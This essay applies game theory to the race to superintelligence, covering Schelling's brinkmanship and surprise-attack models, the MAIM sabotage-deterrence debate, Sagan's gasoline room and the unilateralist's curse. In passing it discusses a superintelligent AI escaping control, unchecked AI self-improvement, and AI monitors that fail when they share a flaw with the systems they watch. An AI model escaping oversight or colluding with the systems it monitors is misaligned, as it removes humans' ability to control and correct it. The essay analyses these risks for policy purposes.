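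The fear may also wear off. Schelling noted that surviving one game of Russian roulette is no reason to think the game is safe. But a roulette player can work out the odds from the number of chambers in the gun, while nobody knows the odds for AI. Someone might at first think it equally likely that every new system carries a 10% risk of catastrophe or that none carries any risk. After ten systems without a catastrophe, that person should give the first possibility only about a 26% chance. People could easily make the mistake of reasoning this way even if later systems were more dangerous than earlier ones.

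Finally, the danger continues after one AI developer quits, because the other keeps building, whereas both climbers can move away from the edge once one concedes. Under the pessimistic beliefs that made the race a stag hunt, the chance of catastrophe was 60% with two racers and 50% with one, so quitting would remove only a sixth of the danger. It would help much more in the version that resembled Chicken, where the risk fell from 90% to 10%.

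### Crises that do fit

Schelling's theory applies better to governments that quarrel over the resources needed to build AI. Taiwan is the clearest case, because its factories make most of the world's most advanced chips. Suppose China blockaded the island and demanded political concessions, and the United States sent ships to break the blockade. Each day the two navies spent close together would carry some risk of war. Either government could end the danger by backing down, which would mean lifting the blockade for Beijing or accepting China's terms for Washington.

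Beliefs about AI could make such a crisis much worse. A government would find backing down far more painful if it expected to lose the race to superintelligence without Taiwan's chips. If backing down is worth −100 instead of 40 in the earlier example, a side presses on until the risk reaches 20%, and if both governments feel this way, neither gives in before then.

American controls on chip sales are not brinkmanship by themselves, because they harm China steadily without creating a risk of disaster that neither government can control. That would change if, for example, American ships began stopping cargoes at sea or China responded to the controls with military pressure on Taiwan.

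An attack on a rival's data centres could also be brinkmanship, if the attacker demanded an end to a particular project and even a small strike might lead to war. But the rival would need a way to prove that it had stopped. If the attacker could not tell, the rival would have little reason to concede, because conceding would not make it safe.

AI could also supply the element of chance in an ordinary military crisis. Schelling's ideal device was a little black box containing a roulette wheel. The wheel would spin once a day, with a known probability of starting a total war, and its owner could not switch it off until the enemy complied. A government that let an AI system control some of its forces would have something like this box, because the enemy could no longer rely on the good sense of that government's leaders. But Schelling wanted the enemy to know the odds, and with an unpredictable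 AI system even the owner would not know them.

### The burglar on the stairs

Schelling had a second theory of how two sides reach a disaster that neither wants, and it is closer to the AI race. Schelling (1958) first presented it in a RAND paper, *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, where he asked whether a small fear of attack could grow as each side worried about the other's worries. In the version he included in *The Strategy of Conflict*, a man goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the man is about to shoot, or may think the man expects *him* to shoot, so either of them may fire in self-defence.

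Neither man on the stairs makes a demand or wants the other to feel more afraid. Their situation resembles that of developers who hurry because they expect their rivals to. Schelling saw that the problem also arises between people who aren't enemies, such as business partners who could each run off with the firm's money. AI companies that have promised one another to pause are in the same position.

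His model gives each side 1 if there is no attack. A surprise attack is worth 0.5 to the attacker and −0.5 to the victim, and if both attack at once, each gets 0. Peace is therefore best for everyone. But each side has some chance of attacking anyway, through madness or a mistake. If the rival's chance of doing so is *P*, then

- holding back is worth (1 − *P*) − 0.5*P*;
- attacking is worth 0.5 × (1 − *P*).

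Holding back is better as long as *P* is below 50%. If each side has a 20% chance of attacking by mistake, both hold back, and thinking about each other's fears does not push the figure above 20%. If the chance for either side is above 50%, both attack at once. Schelling had expected fear to build up gradually, but in this model it doesn't affect what either side chooses until one side's chance of attacking by mistake passes 50%. But he assumed that both sides know the true chances. In a real crisis they would be guessing, and rumours could raise their guesses.

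The threshold depends on how much the attacker gains from a surprise attack. If the attack is worth 0.9 to the attacker and −0.9 to the victim, each side holds back only while the other's chance of attacking is below 10%. A technology that increases the advantage of going first therefore makes small doubts more dangerous, even if nobody has become more aggressive. A secret sprint to superintelligence would have this effect if the winner could expect to dominate everyone else.

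The remedy is the reverse of brinkmanship, in which someone rocks a boat to look as if he might lose control. The man on the stairs should instead make it obvious that he will not shoot. Schelling found that a player can gain by giving up some of its ability to surprise the other, or by paying to improve the other's alarm system. He compared this to two distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on the firm's vault. If one of them cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him. In AI, the equivalent might be letting rivals monitor large training runs, which would make a secret sprint harder.

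The burglar story still doesn't match the AI race perfectly. A gunshot ends the confrontation in an instant, but training and improving an AI system takes months, so a developer that sees its rival speeding up may have time to respond. Proof that the leader has no plans to attack would also do little to calm the losing country that Drexler worried about, which might strike simply because it expects to be weaker next year.

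### Does anyone really lose control?

Pauly and McDermott accept that threats of shared risk can work, but they think Schelling left out the people who make the decisions. A stray aircraft doesn't start a war by itself, and even if a nuclear weapon went off by accident, a leader would still have to choose how to respond. Pauly and McDermott therefore replace Schelling's smooth slope with a series of ledges. A climber who slips lands on a ledge, perhaps injured, and decides whether to go further down or climb back up.

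On this view, much of the danger in a crisis comes from leaders' psychology. They may panic, lash out after a humiliation or misread a false alarm. They may also be unable to control their officers and allies. Pauly and McDermott draw on research showing that people at the top of hierarchies tend to overestimate their control over events, and on Robert Jervis's argument that leaders think their opponents are more united than they are. Pauly and McDermott's historical cases illustrate their own argument but do not test it, and the two apply it only to crises between countries that can retaliate with nuclear weapons.

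The correction would apply to a crisis over Taiwan, where somebody would have to order each new step. It may not apply to loss of control over AI, because people might never get to make another decision if a superintelligent system escaped. Schelling's slope may describe a dangerous training run better than it describes the nuclear crises he had in mind, although starting the run would still be a deliberate choice.

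At the end of the Cold War, the historian Marc Trachtenberg made a more basic objection, which *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Hymans, Pauly and colleagues, 2023) revisits. He argued that the belief in inadvertent war rests to an extraordinary degree on one reading of July 1914, in which Europe's statesmen lost control of events because of military timetables. He found little evidence for this reading. In his account, the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, gave up trying to control events rather than losing control of them. Trachtenberg also warned that talk of great impersonal forces gives politicians an excuse. An AI executive who says that the race leaves no choice may be making the same excuse.

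A reply to Trachtenberg published by H-Diplo, a forum for diplomatic historians, disputes his account of 1914. It argues that the approach to the brink cannot be separated from the search for a settlement, because the danger of war pushed governments to compromise. On this view, Germany's late interest in a political solution could have been hard bargaining instead of a decision to fight.

There is also doubt about whether brinkmanship works at all. Joshua Rovner, a contributor to the discussion introduced by Hymans and colleagues, suggests that such threats may neither give leverage nor cause escalation. Another contributor, Janice Gross Stein, points to the war in Ukraine. When Vladimir Putin hinted at using nuclear weapons, the United States warned that it would answer the use of a tactical nuclear weapon with a severe conventional response. It neither gave in nor made nuclear threats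 of its own. Pauly and McDermott reply that Russia may have left too little to chance, and that luck may have mattered more than people like to admit.

Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, finds a contradiction in Schelling's advice. In a 1961 book with Morton Halperin, Schelling looked for ways to make an unwanted nuclear war less likely. But that summer, during the crisis over West Berlin, Kennedy read a memo in which Schelling proposed that if nuclear weapons were used, their purpose should be to show the Soviet Union that the risk was rising, and destroying the target would be incidental. Paul Nitze, a Pentagon official at the time, later called this "a mug's game" because if the United States used three weapons, the Soviet Union might use six and the United States twelve, until one side stopped sending messages and launched a full first strike.

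Nitze's objection brings Schelling's two theories into conflict. The brinkman tries to frighten his opponent into giving way, but an opponent who is frightened enough may shoot first, like the burglar. The more the opponent could gain from a surprise attack, the less fear it takes to provoke one. If AI made disarming strikes look easier, a level of risk that once made an opponent back down might make it attack instead.

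Gavin adds that neither of Schelling's approaches resolved the Berlin crisis. It ended through a political bargain, reached by 1963, in which the United States agreed to keep West Germany from acquiring its own nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union dropped its demands on West Berlin. He argues that what states want to do with AI and other new military technologies may likewise matter more than which ones they have. Fear of war may well have helped to produce the Berlin bargain, so his example does not show that risk was irrelevant. But it is a useful warning about Taiwan, where the dispute is decades older than advanced AI chips and an agreement about chips alone would leave most of it unsettled.

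## Could threats of sabotage deter a race to superintelligence?

A government that doubts its nuclear weapons will protect it from a superintelligent rival could sabotage the rival's AI project early. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposed using the threat of such sabotage as a deterrent. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD).

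A state that builds a superintelligence may be able to dominate all others if it controls the system, and it endangers everyone if it loses control. Other states lose either way, so Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect them to sabotage any project that seems close to success. A government that foresees this has much less reason to start one.

The three do not think a racing government's own caution would be enough, because "Better dead than Red" reasoning could lead its officials to accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control. Other countries would share that risk without having a say in it.

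### From spying to missiles

The threatened sabotage would escalate in steps. A state would begin by spying on the rival's laboratories, and might then quietly corrupt a training run so that the model worked badly. If that failed, it could openly attack a data centre's power or cooling with cyberweapons, and then the building with missiles. The last step is to threaten targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest steps gives the rival a chance to back down before anyone fires a missile.

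In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain why they think threats of sabotage would work. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in data centres too large and hot to hide easily underground. Most laboratories have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

Sabotage without rules could easily start a war, so *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes measures to keep the threats stable. Governments would tell one another what they would attack and how far they would go. They would build data centres far from cities, avoid armouring them against attack, and let rivals inspect them. The most clearly forbidden act would be an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge number of AI systems design their successors without human help. Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to hold for some years, until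 governments can move to an arrangement they can verify.

### Punishing use and preventing development

MAIM borrows its name and some of its logic from MAD, but the two work very differently.

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Destruction of the attacker's country | Loss of the AI project, with wider attacks as a last resort |
| Trigger | A nuclear attack | A project that looks close to giving its owner dominance |
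| Evidence of the trigger | Satellites, radar and the explosions themselves | Spying, plus inspections if the developer allows them |
| Chance that the response works | Very high, since a few surviving weapons can do terrible damage | Unknown, since developers can keep copies and rebuild |
| Aftermath | Both countries are in ruins | The developer may rebuild, retaliate or negotiate |

Under MAD, each side can build as many weapons as it likes and is punished only if it uses them. MAIM has to stop a superintelligence from existing, so a state must be ready to attack a country that has not attacked anyone. That resembles preventive war, in which a state attacks to stop a rival from becoming more powerful later. Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, makes this complaint in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that MAD kept the peace because neither side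 could gain from a first strike, whereas MAIM makes first strikes part of the system.

In their restatement of September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM differs from MAD. They call the parallel a teaching device and describe MAIM as pre-emption, not retaliation. They therefore think critics are wrong to ask whether a victim could hit back or identify its attacker. A country whose training run has been sabotaged, they argue, loses the work whether or not it knows who was responsible. They compare MAIM instead to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

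But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while China and the United States both have them. China's first bomb is a more awkward precedent for MAIM. In July 1963 Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against China's nuclear programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev was not interested. In September 1964 President Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack on the Chinese sites, even though China could not yet have retaliated with nuclear weapons. China tested its first bomb a month later. Hendrycks and Khoja could fairly reply that a first bomb did not threaten to let China dominate the world, but the case suggests that governments tolerate more from a rival than MAIM assumes.

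### The missing threshold

Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller objected in 2025 that AI development has no trigger for action as obvious as a nuclear attack. A government would rarely have good enough intelligence about a rival's progress to justify starting a war. They feared that each side would watch the other with near paranoia, producing a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

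Wildeford and Delaney add in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that a developer could approach superintelligence in small steps, none of them alarming enough to justify an attack. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that has long warned about superintelligence, thinks even a recursion would be hard to identify. AI already speeds up AI research, and he expects the effect to grow smoothly, so there may be no particular day on which AI takes over the work. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), where he makes this argument, also points out that a recursion may come too late for anyone to respond. Drawing the line earlier is difficult because a model that is better at programming in general is probably better at AI research too.

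Abecassis also argues that the plan is circular. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes using the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections, but a state may need those inspections to know when to carry out its threat. The state could get around this by threatening harmless AI projects, or targets other than AI, until the rival accepted inspections, but Abecassis notes that states have good reason to resist such blackmail. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest article in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, likewise argues that monitoring a rival's progress is harder than the proposal suggests.

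Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce a superintelligence, which leaves time to act. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have indicated that they would respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. Nobody knows exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, yet no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid.

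This answers only part of the objection. Everybody notices a national blackout, so the only doubt is how large a blackout would provoke a nuclear response. With AI, a government may not know that anything has happened, or may think a recursion has started when it hasn't. Still, the example shows that a vague warning can have some deterrent effect, and Hendrycks and Khoja add that minor sabotage could itself serve as a warning to a rival that it has gone too far.

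### Would sabotage stop the project?

Abecassis doubts that threats of sabotage could deter a race to superintelligence. Developers watch a training run closely, and if somebody corrupts it they can restore an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games about superintelligence that Abecassis describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, but both kept going at a slower pace.

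Physical attacks have similar problems. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a country can rebuild a data centre or move its training elsewhere. Mazarr thinks neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. The huge, exposed data centres that Hendrycks and Khoja describe may be easy to find and damage, but a national programme is harder to destroy because the country can keep copies of a trained model in many places.

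How reliable would sabotage need to be? Suppose that a superintelligence is worth 1,000 to the country that builds it, and that the project costs 10. (The numbers are invented.) If the chance of successful sabotage is *s*, the country can expect

1,000 × (1 − *s*) − 10.

This is positive until *s* reaches 99%. If the prize were worth only 100, sabotage with a 90% chance of success would be enough to deter the project. The belief that the winner takes nearly everything therefore makes states want to sabotage a project, but also makes the project harder to deter.

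A harsher threat could deter with a lower chance of success. If successful sabotage also did 500 points of damage to the rest of the country, a 66% chance of it succeeding would be enough. Abecassis thinks MAIM would have to move in this direction, from denial, which makes the forbidden act likely to fail, to punishment, which makes the culprit suffer whether or not the act succeeds. Denial is usually the more stable kind of deterrence. Punishing a country for an AI project would mean attacking things unconnected with AI, which could easily escalate.

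Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr see another weakness in the threat of sabotage. A country would lose about as much by giving up its AI project as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats can be useful even against a government determined to race. It would have to divert money from research to protection, and it might avoid the methods its rivals had promised to attack, such as a recursion. If it armoured its project and refused to talk, its rivals would at least know what it was planning. This is a more modest hope than the name MAIM suggests, but slowing a race could still be worthwhile if the two governments used the time to negotiate.

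### Would anyone carry out the threat?

A country considering sabotage also has to worry about retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that under the 2018 American nuclear policy, the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A missile strike on an American data centre would be even more provocative. China's leaders might decide they would rather risk American domination than nuclear war.

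The United States could encourage that conclusion by promising massive retaliation, protecting its data centres and concealing its progress. Wildeford and Delaney call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without firm agreement on what would provoke an attack. Mazarr thinks threats of sabotage could speed up the race, since a country that reached superintelligence quickly enough could prevent the attack.

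Hendrycks and Khoja argue that most of these dangers come from the race itself. A state that is far behind, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals' projects or stealing their models. MAIM gives it milder options and encourages governments to discuss them in advance. They also expect opinion to change as people grasp the stakes, and point out that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. They are right that rejecting MAIM would not remove the temptation to attack. But making attacks on data centres respectable could remove a restraint that now holds back nervous governments.

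*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the conditions that would push leaders towards preventive war. The newsletter Import AI took the study to mean that AI could make war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) place Burdette and his colleagues among those who think preventive conflict least likely, and Hendrycks and his colleagues, who wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, among those who think it most likely.

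These beliefs create a problem for MAIM. Its threats are hard to take seriously unless leaders think that a rival's superintelligence would ruin their country, but leaders who think so are also more likely to start a war. Import AI describes a similar dilemma for people who advise governments, because explaining how powerful AI might become could make an attack more likely.

A narrow lead might not provoke anyone. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that nothing special happens if the United States reaches superintelligence a week before China, but that a large gap in what the two countries' systems can do would frighten China. A defender of MAIM pointed out in a reply to Wildeford and Delaney, however, that a short lead could become a large gap if AI began improving itself quickly. On that view, stealing a rival's model would also count as a maiming attack, since it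 would close the gap without destroying anything.

Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres. Chip factories and data centres are easier to see than a change in how a laboratory does its research, and easier to attack before the danger becomes acute. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, similarly proposed in *Time* in 2023 an international agreement whose members would be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. An early line solves much of the monitoring problem, but it means giving up or delaying many benefits of advanced AI. Governments would probably accept that only if they already feared losing control of the technology.

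### Has any government adopted MAIM?

Neither Washington nor Beijing appears to have adopted MAIM as policy or formally rejected it. In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, came closest to putting something similar on the American agenda with *Superpowers and AGI*, which recommends a planning exercise on when and how the United States might step in to keep China from building AGI. It also recommends that the government prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first.

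Jacob Stokes, who wrote the report, included strikes on Chinese data centres among the options to consider. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, warned that such strikes would risk a shooting war between nuclear powers. *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards, makes the idea sound more settled than it was, since the report's formal recommendation was for an exercise.

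The CNAS plan also lacks the "mutual" part of MAIM, because the United States would try to stop China's project while continuing its own. The report itself argues that building AGI would not automatically make either country dominant, which weakens the case for risking a war to stop China from building it.

Data centres have already been attacked for other reasons. In March 2026 Iranian drones hit Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, in retaliation for the American and Israeli campaign against Iran. Balents (2026), in *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready*, calls this the first deliberate physical attack on private data centres. Wildeford and Delaney had argued in 2025 that most people considered such strikes unacceptable, and fewer people may think so now. But Iran was already at war and was not trying to stop a superintelligence, so the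 attack is poor evidence that a government would start a war to stop one.

### Reassuring a rival

Patell and Guest instead consider what the leading country could do so that its rivals need not attack. They use "restraint" to mean an American decision not to threaten the survival of other countries, even if AI made it easy. They call such a threat "trampling".

The rivals would not have to be completely convinced that the United States would not abuse a decisive advantage. Suppose that China would lose 1,000 if the United States trampled it, and 200 in a preventive war that removed the danger. War then looks better to China if it puts the chance of being trampled above 20%. If China were certain that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage, it would hold back only if it put the chance of abuse below 20%. But if China saw only a 60% chance that such an advantage was possible,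 and a 70% chance that the United States would get it if so, it would hold back as long as it put the chance of abuse below about 48%.

Even that may be difficult. A promise that restrains the United States today might mean little once the country is strong enough to ignore everyone else. The next president might also want different things from the one who made the promise, or the same president might change after gaining so much power.

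Patell and Guest look for promises that a government would be penalized for breaking. Spending money to show good intentions does not work, because a government that planned to dominate its rivals would also gladly pay to avoid a preemptive attack. A public pledge is a little better, but American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary. A more promising option is a deposit that the United States would get back only if it kept its word, though it would be hard to make the deposit large enough to outweigh the gains from dominating the world.

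They also suggest regular diplomacy and changes to AI systems themselves. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. Special hardware might stop a model from having certain dangerous abilities, but it could take several years to develop. Patell and Guest think each measure would probably be inadequate alone, but several together might reassure a rival.

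A system that could not help anyone dominate another country would be the best reassurance, but nobody knows how to make AI refuse harmful requests reliably. Even if somebody did, China would have to check that there were no secret systems elsewhere. Restraint faces the same problem as MAIM, because each side needs to see what the other is building. But restraint can work with more uncertainty, since a doubtful rival only has to be persuaded to wait.

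Hendrycks and Khoja write that states cannot trust a rival not to use superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest object that this ignores the possibility of building trust deliberately. They claim only that restraint deserves comparison with the other strategies, not that it is the best one.

Mazarr's alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, combines reassurance with protection. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also keep up in AI, watch for dangers, and protect its data centres and the rest of society. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

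Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so he sees no single moment when a rival would be tempted to strike. If he is right, hiding and armouring data centres should calm both sides, because an attack would achieve little. But if a few months of secret work could decide the race, the same precautions might look like preparation for that work, which is why *Superintelligence Strategy* advises against them. McNamara had a similar worry about missile defence. Protecting submarines and nuclear command systems is less divisive, because it makes a country that falls behind in AI less desperate without hiding anyone's research.

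## What does Sagan's gasoline room say about competing AI developers?

Threats of sabotage make sense only if it matters a great deal who gets ahead. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that who was ahead no longer mattered in the nuclear arms race, and he explained why with an image of two enemies standing in gasoline.

### A question about parity

On 20 November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, an ABC television film about a nuclear war. Conservatives such as the columnist William F. Buckley thought the film defeatist. The newsman Ted Koppel told John Mecklin in *An interview with Ted Koppel on the meaning of The Day After* (2018) that ABC asked him to host a discussion afterwards because of the controversy. The panel included Sagan, Buckley, Robert McNamara and Henry Kissinger.

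A little over an hour in, a woman in the audience asked whether the nuclear freeze, a popular proposal for both superpowers to stop adding weapons, wouldn't endanger the free world if adopted now. She cited the Soviet physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov, who thought the West had to reach parity before the Soviet Union would negotiate seriously.

Sagan described "a room awash in gasoline" with two implacable enemies in it. One has 9,000 matches and the other has 7,000, and each is concerned about "who's ahead, who's stronger". He said both superpowers had far more weapons than they needed to deter each other, and that the remedy was "to reduce the matches and to clean up the gasoline". The quotations come from a full transcript, *Discussion panel held immediately after the broadcast of The Day After* (2016), and the passage is about 64 minutes into the ABC News recording of the programme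 (1983).

People often misquote Sagan's image. Today in Science History's *Carl Sagan Quotes* gives a version that the scholar Kristen Ghodsee wrote down from memory in a 2011 book, in which the enemies stand waist-deep in gasoline, one with three matches and the other with five. The small numbers undermine Sagan's point about gross excess. Earlier in the programme he had said that the United States had 9,000 strategic (long-range) warheads, so each of his matches stood for roughly one warhead.

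Sagan claimed that the number of weapons stops mattering once both sides have far more than they need. He put the danger line at very roughly 1,000 strategic weapons, when the world had about 18,000, and he believed that a country with well under 1,000 could still deter an attack. The gasoline room is usually taken to mean that the number is irrelevant because a single match would burn both enemies. That follows from the picture, but Sagan did not say it, and he did not think that one warhead would end civilisation.

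General Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, answered that Sakharov himself had suggested the United States might have to deploy a new missile, the MX, to bring the Soviets to the bargaining table. Surplus weapons, the extra matches in Sagan's image, may therefore help in a negotiation even if they have no military use. Scowcroft and Kissinger also objected to very small arsenals. Scowcroft said that if the superpowers had only 500 or 1,000 weapons each, other countries could hope to catch up.

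### What would the fire have done?

Sagan was studying the danger he described, and on the programme he spoke of a real possibility of human extinction. A month later, he and four colleagues published a paper in *Science* on what they called nuclear winter. They calculated that smoke from burning cities and dust from explosions could block most sunlight and cool the middle of continents to between −15 and −25°C. Even 100 megatons exploded over cities, a small part of either arsenal, might cause freezing weather in summer.

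Buckley called this very good news, reasoning that the Soviet Union would not launch a first strike that would destroy it too. Sagan, to his own surprise, agreed. The scorpions in Oppenheimer's bottle are safe only if the victim can sting back, but nuclear winter would harm an attacker even if the victim did not retaliate. Losing control of AI would likewise harm its developer even if no rival retaliated.

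The 1983 model left out winds and the heat stored in the oceans. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model and found milder cooling, closer to autumn than winter. Sagan's team concluded in 1990 that a full-scale war would cool northern land by 10 to 20°C in midsummer. In 2007 Alan Robock and colleagues found a smaller drop, averaging 7 to 8°C across the globe, but it lasted for years because the soot rose too high for rain to wash it out. A 2022 study led by Lili Xia estimated that more than five billion people could die after a war between the United States and Russia, mostly from hunger.

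Scientists still disagree about how much would burn in a nuclear war and how high the smoke would rise. In 2018 a team at Los Alamos modelled a war between India and Pakistan and found too little soot in the upper atmosphere to cool the climate much. Extinction now looks less likely than Sagan suggested, and his threshold of 1,000 weapons was always uncertain, but mass famine remains a serious possibility. Nobody can settle the matter by experiment, and Sagan and Richard Turco joked in 1990 that full verification was impossible, "at least not more than once". AI researchers can't settle the risks of superintelligence by experiment either, and they lack the well-understood physics that the climate modellers could start from.

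### What are the matches, and what is the gasoline?

Very few dated sources, if any, use Sagan's room to describe AI. The broadcast has had more influence. In a talk on 9 March 2023 called "The A.I. Dilemma", Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology played a clip from it as a model for public debate about AI. A transcript published by Touch the Future shows that the clip was Koppel's introduction, not Sagan's answer. Three years later, in the Center for Humane Technology's *A Conversation with the Team Behind "The AI Doc"*, the two called for a *Day After* for AI. One of their guests, the film-maker Daniel Kwan, said that such a film is hard to make because nuclear war has one obvious worst case, whereas AI could go wrong in many ways.

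Other writers have used different images of fire and explosion. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a sceptical talk, compares the first atomic test to throwing a match into dry leaves before turning to fears of runaway AI. Truthdig's *The Madness of the Race to Build Artificial General Intelligence* describes a neighbour whose chemistry experiment might help cure cancer or might flatten the apartment building. The neighbour resembles an AI company more closely than the enemies in Sagan's gasoline room do, because he hopes to do some good.

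Applying Sagan's image to AI requires deciding what the matches are. They could be advanced models, but a count of those could be out of date within weeks. People can copy a model, which they cannot do with a warhead, and as Harris and Raskin put it, "nukes don't make stronger nukes", but AI makes stronger AI.

The matches could also be the firms that train the models, or the chips they use. Chips are the easiest to count and withhold, but developers need them for safety research too, so fewer matches would not necessarily mean a smaller risk of fire. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports on a model of the industry in which limits on computing power do not always help. When there are only a few firms, giving them more resources may make their systems safer, because they then have enough to work on safety as well as capability.

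The gasoline stands for whatever would let one failure become a catastrophe. Poorly defended power grids, hospitals and laboratories fit this well. Unsolved alignment fits less well, since a system that pursues the wrong aims is more like a match that lights itself. But it is still partly a shared danger, like the gasoline, because no developer has a reliable solution and all of them depend on similar methods.

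### Five developers with a 2% risk each

Sagan's room holds two people, but Elie Wiesel, a writer and Holocaust survivor on the same panel, said he was less afraid of the big powers than of small nations that might one day get the bomb. Koppel told Mecklin 35 years later that this was the smartest point of the evening. Wiesel's concern also applies to AI. In *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, Adam Gleave observed that several countries now have frontier developers and argued that people are only as safe as the least safe model.

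Suppose, using invented figures, that five developers each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe over the whole course of the race, and that the risks are independent. The chance that all five avoid one is 0.98 to the fifth power, or about 90.4%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 9.6%. Each developer could truthfully call its own risk small, even though the total risk to everyone would be nearly five times as large.

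| Developers | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Five at 2% each | 9.6% |
| Four at 2% each | 7.8% |
| Five at 1% each | 4.9% |
| Four at 2% and one at 20% | 26.2% |
| One at 20%, with no others | 20% |

When one of the five developers is reckless, each of the other four adds little to the total risk. If one of the careful four stopped, the risk would fall only from 26.2% to 24.7%, but if the reckless one became as careful as the rest, the risk would fall to 9.6%.

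But the risks are probably not independent. Developers hire from one another, read the same research and train their systems in similar ways, so a flaw in one system may well be in the others too. In the extreme case, the whole 2% comes from a single flaw that either all the systems have or none do, and the chance of a catastrophe is 2% however many developers there are. In a mixed case, each developer might have a 1% risk of its own, on top of a 1% chance that the common method is fatally flawed, which would make the total risk for five developers about 5.9%.

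Shared methods therefore make the total risk smaller than simple multiplication suggests. With shared methods, closing one company also removes less of the danger, and one repair to the common method protects everybody. But failures would happen together. Some developers hope to use trusted AI systems to monitor suspect ones, and that plan fails if both have the same flaw.

Competition can also change the 2% itself. In the Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model, more teams usually meant a closer race and less safety. In Mattias Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), players compete through an unsafe activity that kills them all if it passes some unknown threshold. The danger arises because there are at least two competitors, but adding more makes them less reckless. The two models differ on the effect of developers beyond the second, but in both, the arrival of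 a rival makes a developer take chances it would otherwise avoid.

### The most optimistic developer decides

Unlike the enemies in Sagan's gasoline room, who know they are holding matches, an AI developer that believes its system is safe does not think it is risking a fire. This is a problem even among people who wish each other well.

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group of people who all care only about the common good. Each can take a step that would affect everyone, and each acts on their own judgement. The group will take the step more often than it should, because one person overestimating the benefits is enough. Bostrom and colleagues call this the **unilateralist's curse**.

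Suppose that a new kind of system is too dangerous to release, and that each of five developers has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they decide separately, the chance that at least one releases it is 41%. If they agree to release it only when a majority thinks it safe, the chance falls below 1%. Bostrom and colleagues propose a similar principle, which would discourage people from acting alone when others in the same position have decided not to act.

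Voting doesn't help if all five developers rely on the same faulty test, because they will all be wrong together and the chance of release will still be 10%. Giving every developer a veto would guard better against bad releases, but if each had a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a harmless system, the group would block it 41% of the time.

Bostrom and colleagues assume that nobody gains personally by going first, but AI developers do, which gives them a reason to believe estimates that favor going first. Polborn reaches the related conclusion that, among selfish competitors, whether a given level of danger can last depends only on the most reckless one. In either case, good intentions among most developers would offer little protection.

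### Is it meaningless to be ahead?

Sagan's image fits competing AI developers if the danger is loss of control. When two developers each have an independent 20% chance of losing control of their systems, the chance that at least one does is 36%, and which developer was leading makes no difference to the victims. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) lists an AI victory among the possible outcomes of a race to superintelligence. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who has taken in the stakes. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes him and describes AI leaders who fear losing control if they press on and falling behind if they slow down.

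Leopold Aschenbrenner would reply that a comfortable lead gives developers time to work on safety. In "Situational Awareness" he suggested that having a lead of a year or two rather than a month or two might decide whether people get through the period when AI systems start to improve themselves. Sagan's room has no equivalent of this benefit, because 2,000 extra matches make nobody safer.

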